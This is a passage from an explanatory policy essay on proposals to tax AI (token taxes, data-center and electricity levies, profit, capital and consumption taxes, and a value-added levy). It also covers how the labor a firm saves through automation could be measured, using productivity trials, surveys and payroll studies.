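A fixed charge per token has the opposite problem. If the insurer buys 60 billion tokens at $10 per million and the charge is 30 cents per million, the tax is $18,000, as before. After a tenfold price drop, the tax is still $18,000, but that is now 30 percent of the insurer's AI bill.

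Tom Steyer proposed this type of charge as a candidate for governor of California. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026) describes it as "a fraction of a cent" for each unit of data that large AI companies process, and notes that he didn't specify the fraction. If the unit is a token, even a hundredth of a cent would be $100 per million tokens, ten times the price in this example.

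### Should businesses pay it?

In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood support token taxes only on final consumption. Someone who pays for a chatbot to plan a vacation would be taxed, but an insurer that buys AI to produce something else would be exempt. They suggest collecting the tax through a sales tax or a value-added tax (VAT), which businesses pay at each stage of production and reclaim on their purchases.

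Their reason is a result that the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees published in 1971. Roughly, a government that can tax what consumers buy should not raise money by taxing what firms use in production, because firms will then choose inputs to reduce their tax and the economy will produce less from the same resources. Suppose an insurance claim costs $10.00 to handle with a clerk and $9.80 with AI. A 3 percent tax raises the cost of the AI to $10.09, so the insurer uses the clerk. Handling the claim then takes 20 cents more in resources, and the government collects no AI tax on it.

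The result is less clear if the tax system already distorts the choice. Casar's office argues that the AI tax would help cancel the tax break companies get when they automate a job. If payroll tax accounts for 50 cents of the clerk's $10.00, the clerk uses only $9.50 in resources, and the AI tax steers the insurer to the option that uses fewer resources. But if workers bear the payroll tax through lower wages, there is little distortion to correct.

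Taxing business purchases can also tax the same AI twice. A software firm might pay an AI developer $200,000 for access to a model, use it to build a claims system, and sell the system to the insurer for $600,000. A 3 percent tax on both sales comes to $24,000. If the developer had built the claims system itself, there would be one sale and the tax would be $18,000. The extra $6,000 gives the two companies a reason to merge, even if merging wouldn't improve the software. Michel makes the same objection to taxing chips and data centers, because the added cost would build up at each stage of production.

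Politicians have tended to propose the reverse of what Korinek and Lockwood recommend. Bloomberg Government quotes Steyer's campaign as saying that his tax would apply to "large-scale corporate AI use — not consumers," and Casar's earlier outline had higher rates for corporate users than for individuals. Focusing on businesses makes sense if the aim is to charge for replacing workers, since businesses do the replacing. Korinek and Lockwood's version of a token tax would raise revenue from consumers without charging anyone for automation, so the insurer's vendor would owe nothing on the $600,000.

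They make an exception when a tax on technology that replaces labor would steer inventors toward tools that make workers more productive, and other ways of redistributing income are costly. Citing work by Korinek and the economist Joseph Stiglitz, they accept that the tax can then be worth some lost output. This works only while labor still has substantial economic value.

Korinek and Lockwood object more firmly to taxing computing power. They class a tax on AI hardware as a tax on capital, and their Brookings article compares it to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. They would reserve it for a hypothetical later economy in which AI systems use a growing share of resources for themselves, leaving less human consumption to tax.

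### Data centers and electricity

Two proposals in Congress would tax the physical infrastructure anyway. Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, wants to tax the gross receipts of companies that operate data centers in the United States. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* suggests a "low single-digit rate." Wyden released draft legislation in October, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026). The package would also remove several tax breaks for data centers.

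Receipts are hard to measure when a company uses its own data center to run its own AI service, because no sale takes place. Wyden's staff therefore propose a "deemed minimum" for the largest operators and customers. The minimum would add part of the cost of the buildings and equipment to annual expenses such as rent, wages and electricity, then add a profit markup. The operator would pay tax on this amount or on its actual receipts, whichever was higher.

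Suppose a data center cost $10 billion and has annual expenses of $1 billion. If the law counts a tenth of the initial cost each year, adds the annual expenses and applies a 20 percent markup to the total, the deemed receipts are $2.4 billion, and a 2 percent tax on them is $48 million. The operator would owe that amount even if it reported only $1.5 billion in receipts, on which the same rate would yield $30 million. The $2.4 billion is hypothetical, but it is calculated from recorded costs and two percentages set by law.

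Representative Andrea Salinas's bill, H.R. 10102, avoids valuation. It would charge data centers with more than 1 megawatt of capacity 1 cent per kilowatt-hour of electricity used, according to Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. A data center drawing 1 megawatt all year would use 8.76 million kilowatt-hours, which comes to $87,600 at that rate.

Electricity is probably the easiest of these tax bases to measure, but it has little connection to labor. A meter doesn't show whether the electricity was used to process insurance claims or stream films, and a chip that does twice the work per kilowatt-hour halves the tax on that work. Salinas expects to raise $1.76 billion a year, about a thousandth of the roughly $1.8 trillion that the Congressional Budget Office expected payroll taxes to raise in 2026. The consumer group Public Citizen's *response to Senator Wydens data center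 tax proposal* (2026) endorses Wyden's tax and suggests adding one on energy use.

### Ways around the meter

Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office, doubts that officials can define a token. He told Bloomberg Government, before Casar introduced his bill, that digital units can be "multiplied, divided, rearranged" in endless ways. Leddy reports that H.R. 10044 defines tokens as discrete units of data. That definition doesn't fully resolve his objection, because different models split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens, and many also produce tokens, while working through a problem, that the customer never sees.

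Under a fixed charge per token like Steyer's, a vendor could cut its tax by changing how its model splits text. This is a serious objection to such a charge, but it matters less for H.R. 10044, which taxes value, and not at all for a tax on AI sales. A vendor could still hide tokens it used in-house. *Token Taxes* proposes audits in three stages to catch underreporting, starting with cheap tests from outside the system and ending, if necessary, with an inspection of its inner workings.

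Companies could also buy AI abroad. The AI Daily Brief argues that a tax on US providers would in effect subsidize foreign ones, because American businesses would switch to them. Taxes on data centers have a similar weakness. ITIF notes that AI firms are already considering sites in countries such as Brazil and Mexico. Wyden's staff have a plan for data centers in space but leave the treatment of foreign data centers for "further consideration."

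*Token Taxes* proposes collecting the tax where customers use the tokens, as a VAT does, so that an American insurer's purchases would be taxable wherever the provider was based. This looks enforceable for business customers, because the insurer will want to deduct the foreign provider's bill from its taxable profit and so has to record the purchase. But the insurer could instead hire a foreign company that uses AI to handle its claims, and the invoice would then list claims handling rather than tokens.

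Companies could also avoid a tax on AI use by running AI privately. H.R. 10044 partly covers this through its open-weight clause. Wyden's tax would exempt small in-house computing departments that serve only the company's own workforce, as long as the company doesn't sell AI or cloud services. An insurer with its own modest server room would probably pay nothing.

### AI that helps workers

A tax on AI use treats AI that helps workers the same as AI that replaces them. Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* observes that AI sometimes replaces human labor and sometimes complements it, and that this relationship will keep changing. Michel argues that investment in new technology has mostly made workers more productive, so taxing it would hurt the people the tax is supposed to protect.

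Suppose a hospital also spends $600,000 on AI. Its system drafts medical notes so that nurses can see more patients, and the hospital lays off nobody. At 3 percent, it would owe $18,000, the same as the insurer that now employs 30 fewer clerks, which is a small penalty for buying a useful tool. At the rate of about 38 percent needed to replace the insurer's lost payroll tax, the hospital would owe $229,500, even though the government had lost no payroll tax on its staff.

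Congress could exempt AI that doesn't replace workers, but officials would then have to determine which AI qualifies. H.R. 10044 attempts this only for open-weight models. A hospital that ran one on its own servers would owe nothing as long as the model didn't reduce its workforce costs, while a hospital that rented the same model could pay the tax through higher prices from its vendor.

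## The case for taxing profits or consumption, or adding no new tax

A firm that saves money through automation can keep it as profit, cut its prices or raise its employees' pay. Governments can tax profits, spending and wages without finding out why a firm has more money. This is the main argument for relying on broad taxes, and some who make it want no new tax.

The insurer saves $900,000 a year after paying for its AI. The amount the federal government collects from those savings depends on how the insurer uses them.

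| What the insurer does with the $900,000 | Federal tax on it today |
|---|---|
| Keeps it as profit in the United States | $189,000 in corporate income tax, at 21% |
| Raises the pay of the remaining 70 clerks | About $128,000 in payroll tax, plus income tax |
| Cuts its prices to match competitors | None |
| Books it as profit in a tax haven | Little or none |

The first row leaves out the $114,750 in payroll tax that the insurer itself no longer pays on the 30 clerks, which also adds to its profit. Including it would bring the corporate tax to about $213,000, still less than the $229,500 in payroll tax the government lost. Some shareholders would also owe tax on their dividends.

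Competition is a bigger problem for a profit tax. If rival insurers buy the same AI, they will probably cut their premiums, and the insurer will have to follow. Its customers then get the $900,000, and there is no extra profit to tax.

### Taxing profits

Wamhoff and colleagues, of the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, don't endorse any single tax on AI, but they want Congress to at least strengthen the corporate and personal income taxes. One of their options is to slow write-offs, either by returning to the depreciation rules of 2017 or by making firms deduct a machine's cost over the years they use it, as they do in their own accounts. Under the second rule, the buyer of a $500,000 machine that lasts ten years would deduct $50,000 in the first year, and its tax saving that year would fall from $105,000 to $10,500. Its total deduction would stay the same, so the government would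 collect more at first and less later. The insurer rents its AI, so the change would affect it only if data center owners raised their prices.

They also want to tax profits that corporations move abroad on paper. The insurer could, for example, let a subsidiary in a tax haven own its brand and pay that subsidiary $900,000 a year to use it. Bills by Senators Sheldon Whitehouse and Bernie Sanders would tax such profits in the United States if the foreign government barely taxes them.

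Gale, Looney and Patel (2026), in *Corporate tax reform in the wake of the 2025 tax law*, take the opposite approach to machines. They would let firms deduct every investment immediately but end the deduction for interest, which would turn the corporate income tax into a tax on cash flow. The earlier $100 machine just breaks even, so it bears no net tax when its owner deducts the price at once. If the owner borrows the $100 and also deducts the $5 of interest, the tax due a year later drops from $22.05 to $21. That $21 is worth only $20 today, but deducting the price still saves $21 now, so the government has in effect paid $1 toward the machine. Ending the interest deduction removes this subsidy and leaves a tax only on what an investment earns beyond break-even.

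Their tax would also apply to what firms sell in the United States rather than what they produce there. Firms would owe nothing on exports and could not deduct imports, so paying a foreign subsidiary for the brand would no longer reduce the insurer's tax. At a 25 percent rate, Gale and colleagues expect the whole plan to raise more than $4.7 trillion over ten years, or about $1.5 trillion without the border rule. The insurer would owe $225,000 on its $900,000, close to the lost payroll tax.

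The choice between slower write-offs and a cash-flow tax depends partly on how much profit firms make from AI. If a few firms make very large profits, a cash-flow tax collects revenue from them without discouraging ordinary investment, but it collects little if many firms build data centers and roughly break even.

An excess or windfall profits tax applies a higher rate to profit above a normal level. A legislature could define normal as a fixed return on the firm's capital, or as the firm's average profit in earlier years. The insurer used to make $2 million a year, so under the second rule a 30 percent tax would take $270,000 of its extra $900,000. But as a baseline, past profit has the same weakness as past headcount. If a year with few storms doubled the insurer's profit from $2 million to $4 million, it would owe $600,000 under this tax whether or not it used AI.

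In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, Gordon and Patel accept that taxing a true windfall would not reduce the underlying investment, but warn that today's tax system captures windfalls poorly and that any real revenue may be years away. Muresianu would tax unusually large profits through the ordinary corporate tax, by letting firms deduct all their capital and labor costs.

### Taxing the owners

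If investors value the insurer at ten times its after-tax profit, an extra $711,000 a year makes its shares worth $7.1 million more. The owners owe no tax on that gain unless they sell before they die.

Wamhoff and colleagues describe several ways to close this gap. Ron Wyden's Billionaires Income Tax Act would tax gains on publicly traded shares every year. Owners of assets that are hard to value could wait to pay until they sell, but would pay extra to cancel the benefit of waiting. Other proposals would tax the long-term gains of high-income households at the same rates as wages.

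The legal scholar Assaf Harpaz wants a surtax on gains from selling stakes in "AI-intensive" firms, according to *Eyal Reviews Harpaz's Taxing AI*. Under his proposal, Congress could identify these firms by their research spending, their AI revenue or the share of their value that comes from AI. Eyal objects that firms would restructure or relabel their activities to avoid being classified as AI-intensive. The definition also misses firms that merely use AI. The insurer does no AI research and sells no AI, so its owners would probably escape the surtax even though AI produced their whole gain.

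Gordon and Patel prefer to tax all capital income more effectively. They rely on *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026), which estimates the tax rate that owners of capital would pay on income from AI. For investments that only break even, the rate is about 6 percent on new equipment and about 21 percent on new buildings. Larger profits and income from existing assets are taxed at about 28 percent, counting both corporate and capital gains tax. Dynan and colleagues assume an even split between break-even investments and the rest, allow for some evasion, and arrive at an overall rate of 15 percent. By comparison, the richest fifth of households pay an average of 25.9 percent on all their income.

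That difference has a large effect on federal debt over time. In the most extreme of the four scenarios, AI adds 1 percentage point to annual productivity growth for 30 years, 6 percent of workers are pushed out of the labor market, and all the extra income goes to capital owners in the richest fifth. Federal debt in 2056 would be 126 percent of GDP, instead of the 175 percent that the Congressional Budget Office projects. If the same households received the extra income as a mix of wages and capital income, taxed at 25.9 percent, debt would be 81 percent of GDP.

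In *AI, Automation and Taxation*, Bastani and Waldenström (2024) think governments may need to shift taxes from labor to capital if capital's share of income rises. But they think governments should weigh the revenue against the investment and innovation that higher taxes would discourage.

### Sanders's tax in shares

The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (S. 4825), which Sanders proposed in the U.S. Senate in June 2026, would require a large AI company to pay a one-time tax in newly issued shares, enough to give the government half of the company. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the government. If it later gave its employees 10 million new shares, it would owe the government 10 million more.

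The tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI services, AI data centers, the chips and other hardware behind them, or advanced robotics. A retailer that also ran large AI data centers would have to split in two within 90 days. A company that underpaid would owe 60 percent of its equity instead of 50.

Calculating this tax doesn't require valuing the company or measuring its profit. Bearer-Friend and Polcz make the scholarly case for a tax of this kind in *Sharing the Algorithm*. They point out that young technology firms usually report losses for years, so an income tax reaches them late. They expect lawsuits arguing that the tax is an unconstitutional taking of property.

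A government fund would hold the shares and pay out 5 percent of their value each year. Wamhoff and colleagues cite estimates that the fund would start at about $7 trillion and pay each American about $1,000 in the first year. But the bill does not allow payouts that require selling shares, so the cash would have to come largely from dividends. Several leading AI developers make no profit from which to pay them.

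Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute raises a different objection, reported by Leddy in *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*. He doubts that the federal government could stay neutral in regulating, buying from and prosecuting AI companies while owning half of each. The tax also has little to do with who saved labor. The insurer would owe nothing, and its vendor would owe shares only if the vendor were much larger.

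### Taxing consumption

A VAT can tax the savings that a firm passes on to its customers, because they eventually spend the money. If premiums fall by $900,000 and customers spend the difference on goods that carry a 10 percent VAT, the government collects about $82,000. (If premiums also carried VAT, the government would collect that much less on them, and its total revenue would not change.) The same applies to savings that shareholders or clerks receive and spend.

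Muresianu wants the United States, the only developed country without a VAT, to adopt one to cut the deficit and replace part of the income tax. Harpaz would wait until labor income makes up a significantly smaller share of the tax base.

The usual objection is that a VAT takes a larger share of income from poorer households, which spend most of what they earn. It would also tax the 30 clerks while they live on savings or unemployment benefits. Harpaz replies that the government can spend the revenue on the people who lose out. Eyal thinks this answer needs more detail, such as which necessities would be exempt and whether households would get a credit or a cash payment.

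### One rate for wages and profit

Another option is a value-added levy, which Germany and Austria have debated since the late 1970s. It would charge employers' social insurance contributions on all of a firm's value added, instead of on wages alone as they are now. Value added is a firm's output minus what it buys from other firms for production, and consists mainly of wages, profit, interest and rent.

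Before it bought the AI, the insurer paid $5 million in wages and made $2 million in profit, so its value added was $7 million, leaving aside interest and rent. The employer's half of payroll tax was $382,500. A levy of about 5.5 percent on value added would have raised the same amount.

| | Employer's half of payroll tax | Value-added levy |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer before the AI | $382,500 | $382,500 |
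| Insurer after the AI | $267,750 | $349,700 |
| AI vendor, on the insurer's $600,000 | Depends on its payroll | Up to $32,800 |

If the vendor buys nothing from other firms, its levy fully offsets the fall in the insurer's. A firm owes the same whether a dollar goes to wages or profit, so the levy doesn't favor machines over clerks, and nobody has to estimate how many clerks the insurer would have employed. If the insurer passes its savings on to customers, the levy would raise less, about $333,000 in total, and even less if the vendor were abroad.

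A firm can subtract depreciation on its machines under a net value-added levy, but not under a gross one. Under a gross levy, a machine's maker pays on its value, and the buyer pays again as the machine earns back its price. This discourages investment, which is the main objection in Berger, Strohner and Thomas (2017), *Die Wertschöpfungsabgabe bremst Investitionen und Wohlstand* ("The value-added levy slows investment and prosperity").

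*Die Wertschöpfungsabgabe als alternatives Instrument zur Finanzierung der sozialen Sicherung* (Schratzenstaller, Bach and colleagues, 2016) traces the debate over a value-added levy to Herbert Ehrenberg, a Social Democratic labor minister in Germany. Austria's social affairs minister, Alfred Dallinger, took up the idea in 1983 without a detailed plan. Wages were falling as a share of national income in both countries. Opponents called the levy a "machine tax" and Dallinger a machine-breaker (Quart, 2016), although he wanted it to replace existing revenue rather than raise more.

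One later study calculated that in 2005 Austria could have replaced all employer contributions and payroll taxes, which came to 29.3 percent of wages, with a levy of 11.6 percent on gross value added. Manufacturers, builders and hotels would have paid less, while farms, energy companies, banks and insurers would have paid more.

Neither Austria nor Germany adopted the levy. In 2016 Austria's chancellor, Christian Kern, revived the idea, and supporters suggested trying it first on the contribution that funds family benefits. His conservative coalition partner refused, according to *Die Roten und die Wertschöpfungsabgabe*, a hostile commentary by Toegel. In Germany, experts working for the labor ministry concluded in 2017 that a levy would probably help employment in the short run but could later harm productivity, growth and competitiveness. The parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche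 Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, reported in *Wertschöpfungsabgabe im Kontext der Sozialversicherungssysteme* (2025) that the ministry knew of no significant new findings since then.

Italy's regional business tax, IRAP, dates from 1997 and originally taxed wages and profit together, with no deduction for labor costs. An Italian bank challenged it as an illegal second VAT, but the European Court of Justice upheld it in 2006. Critics also said that IRAP penalized businesses with large workforces, according to CIPP's *Reduced tax burden for Italian employers* (2014). After employers complained, the government exempted the cost of permanent employees from 2015.

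*The tax wedge on the employer side in Italy* (Caiumi and Rinaldi, 2024) finds that business taxes added 6.2 percent to an employer's labor costs in 2006. By 2015 they added nothing for permanent jobs, but they have added 3.9 percent for temporary ones since 2012. For firms with permanent staff, IRAP is now mainly a tax on profit and interest.

This is only partly evidence against a value-added levy. Italian employers also paid social contributions, which Caiumi and Rinaldi calculate at about 30 percent of gross pay, so IRAP added to an already heavy charge on wages. The German and Austrian plans would have used the levy to reduce such contributions. Still, a tax designed to treat wages and profit alike came to look like a tax on jobs, and the government removed the part that fell on most jobs.

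### The case for no new tax

Opponents of any new tax point out that existing taxes already collect money from AI. A commentary in Fortune (2026) gives the example of Loudoun County, Virginia, which lowered residents' taxes in 2025 partly because its data centers paid so much property tax. Yale economists, in work summarized by TaxProf Blog, project that rapid AI growth would raise federal revenue by up to $216 billion, or 3.3 percent, in 2030.

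Labor's share of income has also been fairly stable. Muresianu puts it at around 70 percent of US net income since 1940. Bastani and Waldenström find that it was between 70 and 90 percent in most rich countries in both 1995 and 2021, although it fell in the United States. These figures mostly predate capable AI, so they are weak evidence about the next decade.

ITIF's *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* estimates how far the share would have to fall before tax revenue shrank. Its model amounts to this:

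**revenue = GDP × [17% − 17% × (57% − labor's share)]**

The first 17 percent is roughly the ratio of federal revenue to GDP, the second is the average tax rate on labor income, and 57 percent is labor's share of income in 2023. (This share is lower than Muresianu's because income here includes depreciation.) Revenue starts at $4.7 trillion. Because GDP keeps growing, revenue would fall below that level only if labor's share dropped to about 52 percent within a year, 47 percent by the second year or 21 percent by the tenth. Over the past 73 years, the share fell by only about 0.1 percentage points a year.

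ITIF's arithmetic is right, but its test is too easy to pass because it compares each year's revenue with a fixed $4.7 trillion, not adjusted for inflation. Its results imply that GDP grows about 4.5 percent a year, including inflation, so after ten years the economy would be about 55 percent larger in dollars. If revenue were still $4.7 trillion, it would have fallen from 17 percent of GDP to 11 percent, a severe loss for a government whose costs rise with prices and wages.

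The assumed tax rate on labor also looks low. Korinek and Lockwood estimate that three quarters of federal revenue comes from labor, which would put the rate at about 22 percent. At that rate, a fall in labor's share to 30 percent, rather than 21 percent, would be enough to shrink revenue in the tenth year.

ITIF's model also overstates the loss by assuming that income that moves from labor to capital is untaxed. If that income were taxed at the 15 percent that Dynan and colleagues estimate, and labor income at 22 percent, a five-point fall in labor's share would reduce revenue by about 0.4 percent of GDP, or roughly $100 billion a year. That is less than half the loss in ITIF's version. Revenue would probably keep rising in dollars, but more slowly than the economy.

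Whether that is acceptable depends on spending. In Dynan and colleagues' mildest scenario, AI speeds up growth and everyone's income rises in proportion. Federal debt after 30 years is 39 percentage points of GDP lower than projected. Only 2 of those points come from higher revenue relative to GDP, while 30 come from spending that grows more slowly than the economy, partly because Social Security benefits rise only with prices after a person retires. Congress has usually kept most other spending roughly in line with GDP, so Dynan and colleagues warn that the improvement may be partly illusory.

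Muresianu wants Congress to make it easier for displaced workers to find new jobs. Firms could deduct more of what they spend on training, and layoffs would raise their unemployment insurance tax less, or not at all. Muresianu argues that this link between layoffs and tax, which Abbott and Bogenschneider would build on, mainly makes employers reluctant to hire, especially people who are changing careers.

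## Can the labor a firm would have used be measured?

A tax on saved labor, unlike the alternatives, depends on an estimate of the labor a firm would have used without automation. An assessor could estimate how long a person would have taken to do what the AI did, or how many people the firm would otherwise have employed. Researchers have tried both methods, and their results are the best guide to how accurate a tax assessment could be.

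### How long would a person have taken?

The simplest method is to ask the people who do the work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a study by the AI evaluation organization METR, tested how well this works. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, in software projects they knew well. For each task, the programmer forecast how long it would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the programmer could use AI. Because the assignment was random, the tasks done without AI show how long, on average, the other tasks would have taken without it.

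Tasks took 19 percent longer when the programmers could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and after the study they believed it had cut their time by 20 percent. Outside experts were further off. Economists predicted a cut of 39 percent, and machine learning researchers predicted 38 percent.

The slowdown is weak evidence about AI today, because those tools are now long out of date and, as Becker and colleagues noted, AI had less to offer people who already knew a large, complicated project well. The gap between what the programmers believed and what was measured is more relevant to a tax. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, where 1 would be perfect, so they were fairly good at telling long tasks from short ones. But they were wrong about the difference AI made, even about whether it sped them up or slowed them down, and a tax on saved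 labor would apply to that difference. They also had nothing to gain from a wrong answer, unlike an employer filling in a tax return.

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) reported that AI cut the time tasks took by 18 percent for the ten programmers who had also been in the first trial. The confidence interval, roughly the range of effects that fit the data, ran from 38 percent less time to 9 percent more. For the 47 new programmers, the cut was 4 percent, with an interval from 15 percent less time to 9 percent more.

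METR considers these results unreliable and probably too low, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. A pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed. Programmers who ran several AI agents at once also struggled to say how long they had spent on each task.

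This problem will probably get worse. As AI becomes more useful, having people work without it costs more, and fewer people will agree to do it. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study from November, compares two AI models instead. Participants using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with the older Opus 4.6. This is a good way to measure progress in AI, but a tax on saved labor would need a comparison with work done without AI.

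### Asking how many copies of you

Surveys are cheaper than trials. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 programmers, researchers and other technical workers. One question asked how many people with the same skills, but without AI, the respondent's team would need to hire as a replacement. This is very close to the definition of counterfactual labor.

The median answers to that question and two others about the value of people's work were between 1.4 and 2 times what those people would have produced without AI. When METR asked about speed instead, the median answer was 3 times as fast. METR expected the speed figure to be higher because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, even if the project hardly needs one.

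Applying these multipliers to the insurer's 70 remaining clerks shows how much the wording matters. (The survey didn't cover clerks, so this is only an illustration.)

| Multiplier | Clerks needed without AI | Jobs saved | Tax at 15.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4, low end for value | 98 | 28 | $214,200 |
| 2, high end for value | 140 | 70 | $535,500 |
| 3, for speed | 210 | 140 | $1,071,000 |

METR also gives reasons to doubt the answers. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. Seven respondents claimed gains of at least tenfold on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

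### Letting AI make the estimate

*Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) uses an AI model's estimates instead of people's own judgment. Anthropic had its model Claude read 100,000 conversations between users and Claude, and estimate how long each task took the user with AI and how long a competent professional would have needed without it. On average, the tasks would have taken 1.4 hours without AI, and AI cut the time by about 80 percent. Anthropic valued the labor at about $55 per task, using average US wages for each occupation.

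A tax authority might find this method attractive because a model could apply the same standard to every employer, using logs that many firms already have. Anthropic also checked the method against 1,000 software tasks with recorded completion times. Claude's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the actual times, not far below the 0.50 of the developers' own estimates, even though Claude was given only a title and a short description of each task.

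A correlation of 0.44 is much more useful for ranking tasks than for calculating how much tax a firm owes. Random errors mostly cancel out over thousands of tasks, but Claude's estimates tended to be too high, and that bias would remain. Anthropic also warns that the method misses work outside the conversation, such as checking and correcting what the AI wrote. Anthropic lists randomized trials that found time savings of 56, 40, 26 and 14 percent, and one that found the work took longer.

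Like Oberson's imputed salary, this method counts work nobody would have paid a person to do, and better estimates of time would not fix that. Suppose one of the insurer's clerks has eight average conversations with Claude in an eight-hour day. They take about 17 minutes each, or a little over two hours in total, which leaves just under six hours for other work. Without AI, the eight tasks would have taken 11 hours, and all of the day's work would have taken 17.

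The AI's work may also be worse than a person's. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for its employees. An estimate of the labor saved would have to account for quality as well as time.

### Hours saved are not wages saved

Even a perfect measure of time would not show how much a firm saved on wages. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) linked surveys of workers in Denmark to payroll records compiled by the Danish tax authorities, the kind of records a tax authority would use. The 2024 survey covered 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations where chatbots are especially useful, such as accounting, customer support and software development. The records showed each worker's monthly earnings and hours until December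 2024, two years after the launch of ChatGPT.

Many workers said that chatbots saved them time, but neither their earnings nor their recorded hours changed. Humlum and Vestergaard could rule out an average effect larger than 2 percent in either direction. They found no sign of an effect even among people who used chatbots daily or reported saving more than an hour a day, probably because 85 percent of users put at least some of the saved time into other tasks. Some of those tasks were new, such as checking what the AI had written.

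An earlier version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), put the average time saving at 3 percent. For the insurer's 70 clerks, each working 40 hours a week, that is 84 hours a week, or about two full-time jobs. At the clerks' salary, that time is worth $105,000 a year, and payroll tax on that amount would be $16,065. But if all 70 clerks still work full time for the same pay, the insurer's wage bill hasn't fallen and the government has lost no payroll tax. The saved time reduces the wage bill only if the insurer cuts hours, lets clerks go or hires fewer of them.

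The Danish data mostly predate AI agents, which can carry out long tasks on their own. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) reports more recent data from 718 firms, up to March 2026. After firms adopted coding agents, their engineers produced 30 percent more lines of code and submitted 23 percent more batches of code for review. But the firms did not complete significantly more software tasks or projects, and Chen and Stratton could rule out an increase above 12 percent. Reviewing had become the bottleneck, because reviews took longer and more of the code needed revision. An assessor who counted only the time saved on writing code would overstate how many engineers the firm could do without.

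### How many people would the firm have employed?

The alternative is to estimate headcount directly rather than task by task. Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't is misleading, because they differed before AI arrived. In Denmark, chatbot users whose employers encouraged chatbot use earned about 9 percent more than similar workers who neither used chatbots nor were encouraged to, but Humlum and Vestergaard found that the whole gap predated ChatGPT.

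Economists often deal with this by comparing changes instead of levels, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose that in the year the insurer went from 100 clerks to 70, similar insurers without AI cut their clerks by 5 percent. Economists using this method would assume that the insurer would also have cut 5 percent without AI. The baseline is then 95 clerks, the AI replaced 25 of them, and the payroll tax on those 25 jobs is $191,250.

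This method assumes that the insurer's headcount would have moved with the other firms' if it hadn't bought AI. Researchers can check whether the firms moved together in earlier years, but not whether they would have done so in the year being estimated. If the insurer was about to lose a big client, the method would also attribute the resulting job losses to AI.

A related method, synthetic control, is better suited to a single case. It uses a weighted average of comparison firms rather than a simple one, with the weights chosen to match the insurer's history as closely as possible. Economists have used it to study, for example, how a tobacco control program in California affected smoking there. Suppose a mix of 60 percent insurer A and 40 percent insurer B tracks the insurer's past staffing well. If A has since grown from 100 clerks to 104 and B has shrunk from 100 to 90, the baseline is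 98.4 clerks. With the weights reversed, it is 95.6. If both mixes fit the past about equally well, the choice between them changes the tax by about $21,000.

Researchers judge whether a gap might be due to chance by repeating the calculation for each comparison firm, as if that firm had adopted AI. With 19 comparison firms, the strongest possible result is that the insurer has the largest gap of the 20, which would happen by chance one time in 20.

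Both methods need firms that don't use AI, and those are disappearing. By late 2024, about 40 percent of workers in the Danish occupations whose employers did nothing to promote chatbots had used them at work. If clerks at a comparison firm quietly use AI, the insurer's savings look smaller than they are.

### What the studies of firms have found

Researchers using these methods have variously found that AI reduces employment, increases it or leaves it unchanged. At the Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbots, Humlum and Vestergaard ruled out any change in total hours of more than 2 percent by the end of 2024. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) also used Danish payroll records, but with later data and a different definition of adoption. It followed firms that first used AI in 2023 and compared each firm's employment with its earlier trend. After two years,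 adopters had fallen 6 percent further behind their earlier trend than non-adopters had, and by late 2025 the gap was 11 percent.

In the United States, economists at the payments company Ramp and the workforce data firm Revelio Labs matched spending on AI to staffing at more than 21,000 firms. *We can finally say AI isn't killing jobs* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that heavy spenders increased their headcount by 10 percent in the two years after adoption, while light spenders saw no significant change. The heavy spenders' growth may not be due to AI, since adopters were already growing faster and more often had venture capital funding.

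Growth also makes it harder to measure how much labor a firm saved. In *AI as Shared Business Infrastructure*, Barwick, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied small sellers on a Chinese shopping platform that built AI tools into its software. Sellers that adopted the tools received 47 percent more orders and spent less staff time on each. As with the insurer's extra claims, the saving depends on whether the extra orders would have come without the AI. A seller that handles 47 percent more orders with the same ten employees has saved 4.7 jobs if those orders would have come anyway, and none if the AI brought them in.

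A randomized experiment would avoid many of these problems, and one team has run a field experiment on whole firms. *Startups given examples of AI workflows found more uses for the technology* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes the study, which covered 515 startups. Founders who learned how other companies organize work around AI found 44 percent more uses for it than a comparison group, and the groups also differed in tasks completed, customers and revenue. But the experiment varied training rather than access to AI, so it doesn't show what the startups would have done without AI. Nordqvist also cautions against applying the results to established businesses. A tax authority could hardly run the experiment it needs, because it would have to order randomly chosen firms to go without their software for years.

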